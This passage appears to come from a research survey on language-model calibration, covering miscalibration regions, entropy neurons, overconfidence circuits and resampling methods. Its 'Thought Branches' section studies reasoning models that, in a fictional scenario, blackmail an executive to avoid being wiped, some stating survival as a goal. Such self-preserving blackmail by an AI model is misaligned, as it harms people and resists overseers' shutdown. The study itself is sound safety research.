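Grimbly's results also show why calibrating each group is not enough. Recalibrating each language separately cut the calibration error in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05. But if a model answered only the questions it was most confident about, to keep its error rate no higher than in English, it could answer just 7.6% of the questions in the African languages. Recalibration did not raise that share because it kept the confidence scores in the same order. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%.

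### Regions that nobody named in advance

All these studies require somebody to choose the variable. Multicalibration, which *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies to predictors of a language model's reliability, covers many groups at once, but usually someone must still specify the groups. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, instead search for the groups. They define a miscalibration field over inputs x:

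δ(x) = E[ Y − f(X) | X = x ]

Here f(x) is the model's confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive value underconfidence.

A single answer gives little information about the field. At 80% confidence, the difference Y − f is 0.2 when the model is right and −0.8 when it is wrong, whatever the true probability. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore average the differences over similar inputs, giving closer ones more weight. To measure similarity, they train a small network that maps the language model's final-layer activations to a new space. The network is trained to maximize the average squared value of the estimated field. In the example with two groups, a space that mixes the groups gives an average difference of 0, while one that separates them gives 0.15 and −0.15. The average square is then 0.0225, which is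 exactly the improvement in the Brier score from knowing the group. The network could also raise the objective by isolating every input and fitting noise, so a penalty discourages neighbourhoods with too few examples.

On artificial data with three clusters, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. They then tested 12 base models, meaning models without later training to follow instructions, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The four datasets were two general exams (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), a medical exam (MedMCQA), and HH-RLHF, in which the model judges which of two responses people preferred. In each of the 48 combinations, they marked the regions where the estimated field was below −0.05 or above 0.05, and compared the calibration error of the worse region with the overall error. The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 combinations. These were the four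 largest:

| Model | Dataset | Excess error in worst region | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | HH-RLHF | 0.132 | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.124 | 41% |
| Ministral 3 14B | HH-RLHF | 0.118 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 1B | MMLU-Pro | 0.110 | 0.7% |

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report that the worst region held an average of 41% of test examples in those 18 combinations, although the individual sizes they list average about 26%. Either way, most of the regions are large.

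Searching for a bad region will always find something, so they repeated the whole procedure with shuffled training labels for six combinations. The excess was larger with the real labels in all six, but for Qwen3 8B on HH-RLHF, shuffled labels still produced an excess of 0.063, about half the real one. The sign of the field is also hard to interpret on that dataset, because f is the probability that the first response is better. A judge whose probabilities are too extreme will look overconfident when it favours the first response and underconfident when it favours the second.

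The field can also correct the model's confidence by lowering it where δ is negative and raising it where δ is positive. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, and other methods that use only the confidence score reduced the overall error but often made well-calibrated regions worse. Local correction reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without this side effect. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was greatest where the field varied most across inputs. The comparison somewhat favours local correction because the same field was used to define the regions and make the corrections.

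### Explanations of a miscalibrated model

Miscalibration can also distort explanations. Shapley values and similar methods query the model on inputs with some features replaced, and its probabilities for such inputs can be badly wrong. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, work out the effect on a feature set's predictive power, v(S), which is the reduction in the model's loss from seeing the features in S:

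v(S) = D_KL(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

The first term measures how far the prediction is from the overall class frequencies when every feature is replaced. The second is how much information the prediction from S contains about the answer, and the third is that prediction's calibration error.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the model gives each a 50% probability when it sees no features. When it sees only the features in S, it picks the right class 60% of the time but gives 90% confidence. Those features carry 0.02 nats of information, but the calibration error is 0.31 nats, so v(S) is −0.29 and the features appear harmful even though they are useful.

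Decker and colleagues' fix, ReCalX, builds on temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number to make a model more or less confident. ReCalX groups inputs by the range that their fraction of replaced features falls in, and learns a separate number for each group. It never changes which class the model ranks first. For an image classifier with parts of each picture set to zero, the worst calibration error was 0.262. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted to intact pictures, raised it to 0.306, and ReCalX reduced it to 0.008.

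Recalibration also improved the explanations. On an electricity dataset, removing the three features ranked highest in the original explanations and retraining the model raised its loss by 24%. Doing the same with the top three features in the recalibrated explanations raised it by 33%, so the new ranking better identified the features that mattered. Explanations of images also changed less when the researchers altered the input slightly, though a stable explanation can still be wrong.

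Decker and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in explanations of single predictions, but it is too loose to be useful. At 95% probability, the bound on the mean squared difference is at least 4.9, while the squared difference between two Shapley shares of a probability can never exceed 4. The evidence for single predictions therefore comes from the experiments.

ReCalX applies the same correction to all feature sets of similar size, so it can't correct the errors of two such sets when those errors have opposite signs. Decker and colleagues explained class probabilities, not uncertainty. Attributions of entropy are probably more vulnerable to miscalibration, since the entropy-based games evaluate the model on similarly altered inputs, and a wrong temperature changes the entropy even when it doesn't change the ranking of the classes.

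### Is hallucination a form of miscalibration?

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that many seemingly separate failures of language models are forms of miscalibration. For each failure, they ask which distribution the model produces and which one it should match. This approach works best when the prompt states the target distribution. For example, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, though it should answer 7 only 10% of the time.

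Miscalibration explains only part of hallucination. It explains why a user gets no warning that a statement is false, but not why the model made the false statement. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a calibrated model is still wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Grimbly's recalibration removed most of the calibration error in the African languages without correcting any answers.

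When a model's output is homogenized, such as stories that all have the same plot, it is hard to decide what the output should match. The model's stories may vary far less than those of human writers, yet be close to what most readers would pick as their favourite. Whether the model should match the writers' variety or the readers' preferences is a judgement about what people want from it, and counting right answers can't settle that. A model could also be perfectly calibrated about correctness and still give the same correct answer every time to a question that has many.

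Unnecessary refusals are also ambiguous. The model may overestimate the probability of harm, or it may estimate the probability correctly but refuse at a very low threshold.

Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", and these cases support that description. But they also make a causal claim when they dismiss targeted remedies as patches and urge researchers to address the root, a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. Their main evidence is that training after the base model stage tends to reduce both calibration and diversity, which could happen without one deficit causing the other.

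### Where confidence fails, but not why

The same limit applies to every study of this kind. Overconfidence on medical questions could come from missing knowledge, a misleading question format, or a part of the network that raises confidence regardless of the evidence, and the miscalibration field could look the same in each case. The discovered regions may also lack a recognisable subject. For Qwen3 8B on MMLU-Pro, they mixed questions from different academic fields. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) comes closer to identifying a mechanism, reporting that confidence read from the final layer is best calibrated for English, while somewhat earlier layers are better for nearly all other languages. This suggests which layers to examine, but showing what causes the overconfidence requires changing the network.

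Small regions are the hardest to assess. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the variance of their estimate is at most a constant divided by the effective number of neighbours. The standard error can be as high as 0.11 with 20 neighbours, but is at most 0.011 with 2,000. The Gemma region in the table contains only about eight test questions, so chance alone could easily produce an error of that size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also warn that the method may miss failures on underrepresented groups.

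Errors about rare harm are even harder to find. Suppose a model puts the probability of harm at one in a million for some kind of prompt, and the true rate is one in a thousand. The estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but δ is only 0.001, far below the cutoff of 0.05. In the training objective, this error counts about 22,500 times less per example than a 15-point error, so training does almost nothing to make the network separate those prompts from the rest. Even if we knew the region, we would need about 4,000 labelled examples from it to reduce the standard error to half of δ.

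## Interventions on the parts of language models that set confidence

To find out what makes a language model confident, researchers change its activations while it runs and measure the effect on its output. They may ablate a component, usually by replacing its activation with an average one, steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its activations, or patch it by copying activations from one run into another. The components are mostly attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately and consist of units called neurons.

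These interventions can change token probabilities, stated confidence or correctness, and can change one without changing the others. For example, a model might answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, giving the token "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, and then state that it is 90% confident. An intervention could improve the stated confidence by lowering it to 20%, yet leave the token's probability at 0.6 and the answer wrong.

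### Entropy neurons

A few neurons in a model's last layer can change the probabilities of tokens while hardly affecting which token is most likely. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. They had been puzzling because training penalises large weights, yet these neurons have large output weights with almost no direct effect on the logits.

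Entropy neurons affect confidence through the last two steps of the model's computation. A normalization step divides the final vector by its standard deviation, and an output matrix then converts the result into logits. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 dimensions, and the output matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen directions. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. They don't directly raise any particular logit, but they make the vector longer, so the normalization step divides the whole vector by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

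Suppose the vector has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 17.3 in the ignored directions. The total length is now √(100 + 300) = 20. After normalization, the part that determines the logits is half as large as it would have been, so the logits halve. If there are two tokens with logits of 4 and 0, the probability of the top token falls from

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 0.98 to e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88

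and it remains the top token.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by ablating neurons and measuring the change in the model's loss, which is minus the log probability of the correct next token. They then repeated the ablation with the normalization's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

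In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing the divisor in each normalization step with a constant. This disabled the entropy neurons, as the explanation predicts.

However, these neurons can sometimes change the ranking of tokens. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Ablating entropy neurons was more likely than ablating random neurons to change which of the two sources the model used. This may be because the two answers have nearly equal logits in such cases, so even a small direct effect on the logits can reverse their order.

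### Why an attribution of the top token's rank misses them

The two-token example shows which explanations would detect an entropy neuron:

| Quantity to explain | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the top token | 1 | 1 |
| Logit of the top token, divisor held fixed | 4 | 4 |
| Logit of the top token, divisor recalculated | 4 | 2 |
| Probability of the top token | 0.98 | 0.88 |
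| Entropy | 0.13 bits | 0.53 bits |

If the value function is the top token's rank, adding the neuron changes nothing, so its Shapley share is zero. Its share would be large if the value function were the entropy or the top token's probability, so some point-prediction attributions can also reveal these neurons.

Holding the normalization divisor fixed misses the same effects as using the rank. Direct logit attribution, a standard way to estimate how much each component adds to a logit, holds it fixed to keep the calculation linear. Baroni and colleagues found that the method's estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small were off by 49% of the average size of the true direct effects. The error was zero in the version of the model without normalization.

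### Token-frequency neurons

When a model has no information about which token comes next, its best prediction is the distribution of token frequencies in text. Stolfo and colleagues discovered token-frequency neurons, which move predictions towards or away from this distribution by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. Unlike entropy neurons, they affect the logits directly and treat common and rare tokens differently.

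One of them, in Pythia 410M, lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens, which unexpectedly brings the predictions closer to the frequency distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model gives common tokens more probability, on average, than their frequency justifies. If a word makes up 5% of text and a model gives it a probability of 8%, moving towards the frequency distribution makes the word less likely.

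### Hedging on repeated text

When a passage repeats earlier text, attention heads called induction heads find the previous occurrence and promote the token that followed it, and the model becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues studied this by giving GPT-2 Small 100-token passages, each twice in a row. During the second copy, they kept individual entropy neurons from exceeding their average activation in the first. Capping the most influential neuron reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%, so that neuron had been making the model much less confident. On ordinary web text with repeated six-token strings, the reduction was at most 20%.

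The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and greatly reduced it when the model was confidently wrong. The two-token example shows why training might favour such a neuron. Halving the logits raises the loss from 0.02 to 0.13 nats if the top token is correct, but lowers it from 4.0 to 2.1 nats if the other token is correct. Halving therefore lowers the average loss if the top token is wrong more than about 5% of the time.

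Induction heads help activate the neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, which effectively switches it off, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation fell only to about 8, so the neuron seems to respond to a general signal that text is repeating much more than to the particular token the head promotes. Supplying the same average output during the first copy had little effect, so other components must also be involved.

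Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar output weights, and concluded that these neurons could not explain the difference. But it compared only weights, and further training could change how active a neuron is without changing its output weights.

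### When a model forms its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that a model assesses its answer while answering, rather than only when someone asks for its confidence. The evidence comes mainly from Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Steering the activations at the line break right after the answer changed the confidence the model later stated, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the colon just before the confidence rating had the strongest effect in layers 30–35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

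Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break held information about confidence or only about the answer's content. They copied its activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. The activations at the line break also explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not, so stated confidence is more than a report of those probabilities. In another test, they disrupted the answer's activations and then restored only the line break's activations. This recovered only part of the original confidence, which suggests that other routes contribute.

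A model's stated confidence can also change independently of how accurate it is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to look in a model's activations for information about its actual accuracy, and separate steering vectors to shift its stated confidence. According to *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that the direction for calibration is nearly perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence. Moving a model's activations along one would then hardly move them along the other.

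### Circuits that inflate stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make models state high confidence in wrong answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct factual questions, then had them rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced each wrong answer with the right one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured confidence as the average logit of selected high ratings minus that of selected low ratings. They kept the cases in which the replacement sharply lowered this measure and traced which connections accounted for the drop.

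Removing a circuit of 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74–79% of the gap. In Qwen, the most important components were mostly MLPs in the last third of the network. Eight of the top ten components for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, were also in the top ten for both of the other datasets.

The circuit does not seem to detect whether an answer is right. In Qwen, replacing the original wrong answer lowered the gap by 8.5 when the replacement was the correct answer, by 7.7 when it was another plausible but wrong answer, and by 8.7 when it was an unrelated phrase of similar length. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in what it said, whether or not that is true.

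That conclusion may apply only to the cases they selected, in which the truth made the model less confident. When they analysed cases in which the truth made it more confident, they found a circuit that shared none of the first circuit's top ten components. This selection and the difference in model size could explain why Kumaran and colleagues found a more informative assessment in Gemma.

Zhao and colleagues then steered the top ten components away from overconfidence. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model in which they found a similar circuit, this lowered the calibration error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. For the 3B models, they also compared steering with methods that only adjust the stated confidence, such as Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated to corrected confidence.

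| Model and dataset | Original calibration error | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.074 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.088 |

Platt scaling was better than steering every time, even though the table shows steering at the strength that worked best on the test data. Someone who only wants calibrated numbers therefore has little reason to intervene inside the model. Zhao and colleagues present the improvement from steering mainly as evidence that they found the right components.

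A low calibration error can also be misleading, as Grimbly's results showed. For Llama on PopQA, replacing the components' activations with averages gave a calibration error of 0.018, compared with 0.063 for steering at medium strength. But the Brier score, which also penalises failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, was worse with averaging (0.161 compared with 0.146). With averaging, the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy overall but was a worse guide to which answers to trust.

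### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied confidence expressed in words as well as numbers. They gave Qwen3-4B short logic puzzles. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be, or that it definitely is if the puzzle also rules out the red box.

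They analysed the model with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Uncertainty depended on a small dedicated group of features, while certainty came from a broad set that was active in both kinds of puzzle. Switching off the top 20 uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, whereas switching off the top 20 certainty features left the model's answers to the certain puzzles 100% correct. The model thus appears to sound certain unless something activates the uncertainty features, and its overconfident errors occur when those features activate too weakly.

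Tripling the activation of the uncertainty features corrected nearly all the errors in words, but almost none in numbers:

| How the model had to express uncertainty | Overconfident errors | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "might" or "could" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| A score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Even stated confidence is therefore more than one quantity. In the numerical cases, the model already gave the score of 5 an average probability of 95%, which was too high for these features to change the rating. Zhao and colleagues lowered numerical ratings, but they had selected components specifically for their effect on numbers.

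The features are not specific to English words. Boosting them on errors raised accuracy on the uncertain puzzles from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese and from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian. But in all these tests, Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the features only where they knew the model had been overconfident. A model that hedged on every question would also avoid all these errors. To show that the features are useful in practice, researchers would have to show that the same boost leaves the model certain where its certainty is justified.

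### Attention heads behind confident errors

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, tried to reduce overconfidence in token probabilities by switching off attention heads. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the model's confidence was at least 50%. For each group, they learned which heads the model needed to reproduce its answers. They then switched off six to eight of the most influential heads, chosen from those needed for confident errors and those not needed for confident right answers.

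On MMLU, this gave Llama 3.1 8B a calibration error of 0.049, compared with 0.057 for temperature scaling. Accuracy was 61.2% instead of 60.1%, a negligible difference given the reported spread of 6.3 points. Switching off other sets of heads had very different results:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Selected six to eight | 61% | 0.05 |
| Those needed for confident errors | 20% | 0.47 |
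| Those not needed for confident right answers | 24% | 0.15 |
| Both groups together | 22% | 0.39 |
| Random heads | 21% | 0.43 |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. Removing the heads left the model unable to answer the questions, probably because the model often needs the same heads to reproduce a confident wrong answer and to answer multiple-choice questions at all. If the heads specifically caused confident errors, removing them should have left most of the right answers intact.

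The random heads are also a doubtful comparison for the selected ones. Ren and colleagues describe the random set as matched in size, but Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and losing six to eight at random would rarely reduce the model to guessing, so they probably matched the random set to one of the larger sets. If so, the experiment doesn't show that the selected heads are a better choice than an equally small random set.

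### The smallest change that flips an answer

An intervention can also measure uncertainty. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, steer a model with increasing strength until the meaning of its answer changes. The smallest strength that changes it is the causal robustness margin:

α*(x) = min |α| such that the steered answer differs in meaning from the original

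They choose the direction with the Jacobian lens, which estimates the tokens that a layer's activations are preparing the model to produce. They find the token that the lens ranks first in more of the last ten layers than any other token, then steer all ten layers towards or away from it. The strength α is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation. For Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the average margin was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones.

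The margin by itself is a modest predictor of errors. Across three models and five datasets, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen right one 56% to 75% of the time. Token entropy alone did better in 11 of the 15 model-dataset pairs. Combining the margin with self-consistency, the agreement among ten sampled answers, improved error detection in all 15. Combining the margin with token entropy helped in 11 but made detection worse for all three models on medical exam questions.

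The margin can add information partly because it measures something different from token probabilities. If an entropy neuron halves every logit, the probabilities change but the tokens keep the same ranking. Under greedy decoding, putting another token first therefore takes about the same amount of steering, so the margin hardly changes.

Komanduri and colleagues also tested whether learning a fact increases the margin. They fine-tuned the models on information about selected entities, which raised Llama's accuracy on questions about them from 11.1% to 55.4%. On the questions it newly answered correctly, Llama's average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. The result for Qwen2.5 7B is less convincing. The model's average margin rose by 0.018 for the selected entities but also by 0.016 for entities left out of the training, so most of the increase may have come from fine-tuning in general.

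Wrong answers can also have large margins. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama's wrong answers had an average margin of 0.137, almost as large as that of its right answers on TriviaQA. The margin is therefore least useful for persistent mistakes, which resampling also tends to miss.

### Small models, short answers and changes of style

Most of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest has 27 billion. Some of the findings hold across sizes. Entropy neurons exist in models from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Llama 2 7B, and Zhao and colleagues found similar circuits in Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the findings hold for models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran and colleagues included one such model, Magistral Small, but Mazzaccara and colleagues turned off Qwen3's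 reasoning mode. Reasoning models also did better in Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, so such components may cause less overconfidence in them.

The questions are also narrow, and nearly all have one short answer that is either right or wrong. A page of medical advice can contain twenty claims, some well supported and some not, with no single line break at which to look for the model's confidence in each.

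A more serious objection is that some of these interventions may change only how a model talks. Zhao and colleagues intervene after the model has given its answer, so they cannot make the answer more accurate. When Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the uncertainty features on questions about everyday events, the model changed "can" to "could" in a statement about starting a fire using kindling, although the original was true and needed no hedge. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* tries to avoid such needless hedging by intervening only when a probe classifies an answer as wrong but confident, so its selectivity is limited by the probe's accuracy.

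### Effects on rare outputs

These experiments measured confidence on common questions, where mistakes are frequent, and not how often a model produces a rare harmful output. But the way entropy neurons work implies that a small change in confidence can greatly change the probability of a rare token. Suppose two tokens have logits of 12 and 0. Halving both logits lowers the probability of the likelier token from 0.999994 to 0.9975, which few users would notice, but makes the other token about 400 times more likely. This makes the model more dangerous if the rare token starts a harmful answer, but slightly safer if the likelier token is the harmful one.

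Baroni and colleagues observed a large tail effect in prediction error rather than harm. After they removed normalization from GPT-2 XL, its median loss on the Pile, a large collection of text, rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, but its mean loss rose from 2.44 to 130. A tiny number of sequences caused almost all of the increase in the mean, and Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model was extremely overconfident on them. When they excluded sequences containing tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, the mean loss was 2.40, compared with 2.37 for the original model. Removing normalization changes much more than the entropy neurons, so the entropy neurons may not be responsible for these failures.

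## Resampling studies of where an answer becomes uncertain

Researchers use resampling to find the point in a response at which a model settles on its answer. Interventions on activations can identify the components that set the model's confidence, but not this point. To resample, researchers cut a finished response at a token or sentence, keep the text before the cut, and have the model write the rest again many times. If 60% of the continuations reach the right answer when the cut comes just before a sentence, and 20% do when it comes just after, that sentence made the right answer much less likely.

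### Semantic entropy

Before counting outcomes, researchers have to decide which answers are the same. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to a question and group two answers together if a language model judges that each implies the other. They then use each group's share as its probability in the entropy formula.

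Suppose ten answers are all worded differently, but nine of them mean Paris. The entropy over the wordings is 3.3 bits, while the entropy over the meanings is 0.47 bits.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. The method finds arbitrary errors, such as when a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. It misses errors that the model repeats every time. Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date implies the year, but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate groups and the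 model looked unsure.

### Forking tokens

Semantic entropy measures how much complete answers differ, but not where they part ways. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, single tokens that lead to very different outcomes if the model writes a likely alternative instead. They first had GPT-3.5 write one response to each question. At every position they took each token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from it, and had a second model extract the final answers. The distribution of answers at position t is then

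oₜ = Σ p(w) · oₜ,w

where p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and oₜ,w is the distribution of final answers after it.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" early in its reasoning. The distribution then shifted almost entirely to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, because by then the earlier text had almost determined the answer.

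One of the more surprising forks was in a word problem about electricity use, where an opening parenthesis after the words "weekly consumption" led mostly to the answer $3,528, while an alternative token led mostly to $504. Both answers were wrong, although the right answer had been the most likely one at the start and disappeared partway through.

To test for forks statistically, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far the answer distribution oₜ had moved from the starting distribution at each position. They fitted this curve with straight segments separated by jumps and compared the fit with one that had no jumps. They also estimated a survival rate, the probability that ordinary sampling would produce the whole response without choosing a token that greatly changes the answer distribution.

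| Task | Responses with a jump | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Finishing a story | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin task had no jumps but a low survival rate, because survival also depends on tokens that the model could have written but didn't. Small chances add up over a long response, so if each of 150 tokens has a 1% chance of changing the outcome, the survival rate is only 22%.

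### Separating forks from noise

Some of these apparent forks may be sampling noise. With 30 continuations, an estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already makes likely continuations more common. A few very likely continuations could therefore dominate an estimate and make it noisier.

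Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured the noise directly. They resampled two models with 8 billion parameters each on 100 exam questions. For one model they sampled 200 continuations from each likely token, and for the other they did a similar analysis by sentence. As the number of continuations S grew, the disagreement between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to 1/√S, as expected if the disagreement comes from sampling alone. The curves became smooth except at a few real forks.

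Their lower-compute method uses this pattern by looking for jumps in the distribution of answers, then averaging the estimates between jumps, with more weight on nearby positions. When they resampled every fourth token, five continuations with smoothing were about as accurate as 25 without it. With 100 continuations, smoothing no longer helped. Smoothing was also slightly worse than the raw data around the largest forks, which are probably the ones researchers most want to locate. The method's 90% intervals were far too narrow, containing the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop it.

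Even a precise entropy curve does not show which answers are competing. If a model first gives the answer 12 a probability of 90% and 18 a probability of 10%, and later reverses them, the entropy is 0.47 bits at both points, although the leading answer has changed. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, therefore tracked the whole distribution of answers for 16 models on four sets of questions. They found responses to the same question with similar entropy curves but different leading answers. They also distinguish kinds of failure, such as never favouring the right answer, or favouring it at first and then moving away from it during the reasoning.

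Their counts of how often the leading answer changes are less reliable because they used only 16 continuations at each cut. If two answers each have a true probability of 50%, the observed result (a lead for either answer or a tie) will differ between neighbouring cuts about 64% of the time by chance.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses less compute by cutting each response only once, at a fixed fraction of its length, and regenerating the rest. Right answers reappear more often than wrong ones, so an answer that reappears deserves more trust.

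### From tokens to sentences

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied these texts sentence by sentence, using a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and ten hard mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

They compared two measures of a sentence's importance. For the first, they interrupted the model and made it answer at once, both before and after the sentence. Calculations had the largest effect. For the second, they let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from each point, which gave

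importance(S) = D_KL( p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S) )

where the replacement for S must have a different meaning. Now plans and expressions of doubt mattered most. The measures can disagree because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but inevitable once the model has chosen its plan. Interrupting the model before the calculation prevents the answer, while letting it continue usually produces the calculation anyway.

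A divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made a correct answer more or less likely, so a helpful sentence and a harmful one can have the same importance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) instead defines importance as the change a step makes to the expected outcome. If the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, helpful steps have positive scores and harmful steps have negative ones.

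### Thought Branches and the blackmail scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one chain of thought cannot explain a reasoning model's decision, because it is one draw from a distribution of chains. A model might state a reason and act accordingly, yet act the same way in nearly all the chains that lack that reason.

Macar and colleagues tested this in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the assistant. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Some chains contained statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival."

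Removing such a statement once is not enough, because the model may write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore replaced the sentence, looked for a similar one later in the text, replaced that too, and counted the rounds until the idea no longer reappeared. They call this count the sentence's resilience. They then recomputed the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

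Self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest resilience of any category. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a shift in the probability of blackmail from 50% to 53% would give an importance of about 0.002. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

The measure itself partly produces the result for planning. It keeps only continuations in which the idea never returns, so it selects them by what the model wrote after the cut, and a continuation that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone will seldom end in blackmail. The result for self-preservation has separate support, since inserting self-preservation statements into chains of thought also had almost no effect.

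The experiment shows that stating the self-preservation motive had little effect on the decision. The threat of being wiped may still have mattered, because every continuation began with the emails that described it. Testing the threat's effect would require changing the prompt. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about self-preservation, because they did not look inside the models.

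### Inserted sentences and hidden hints

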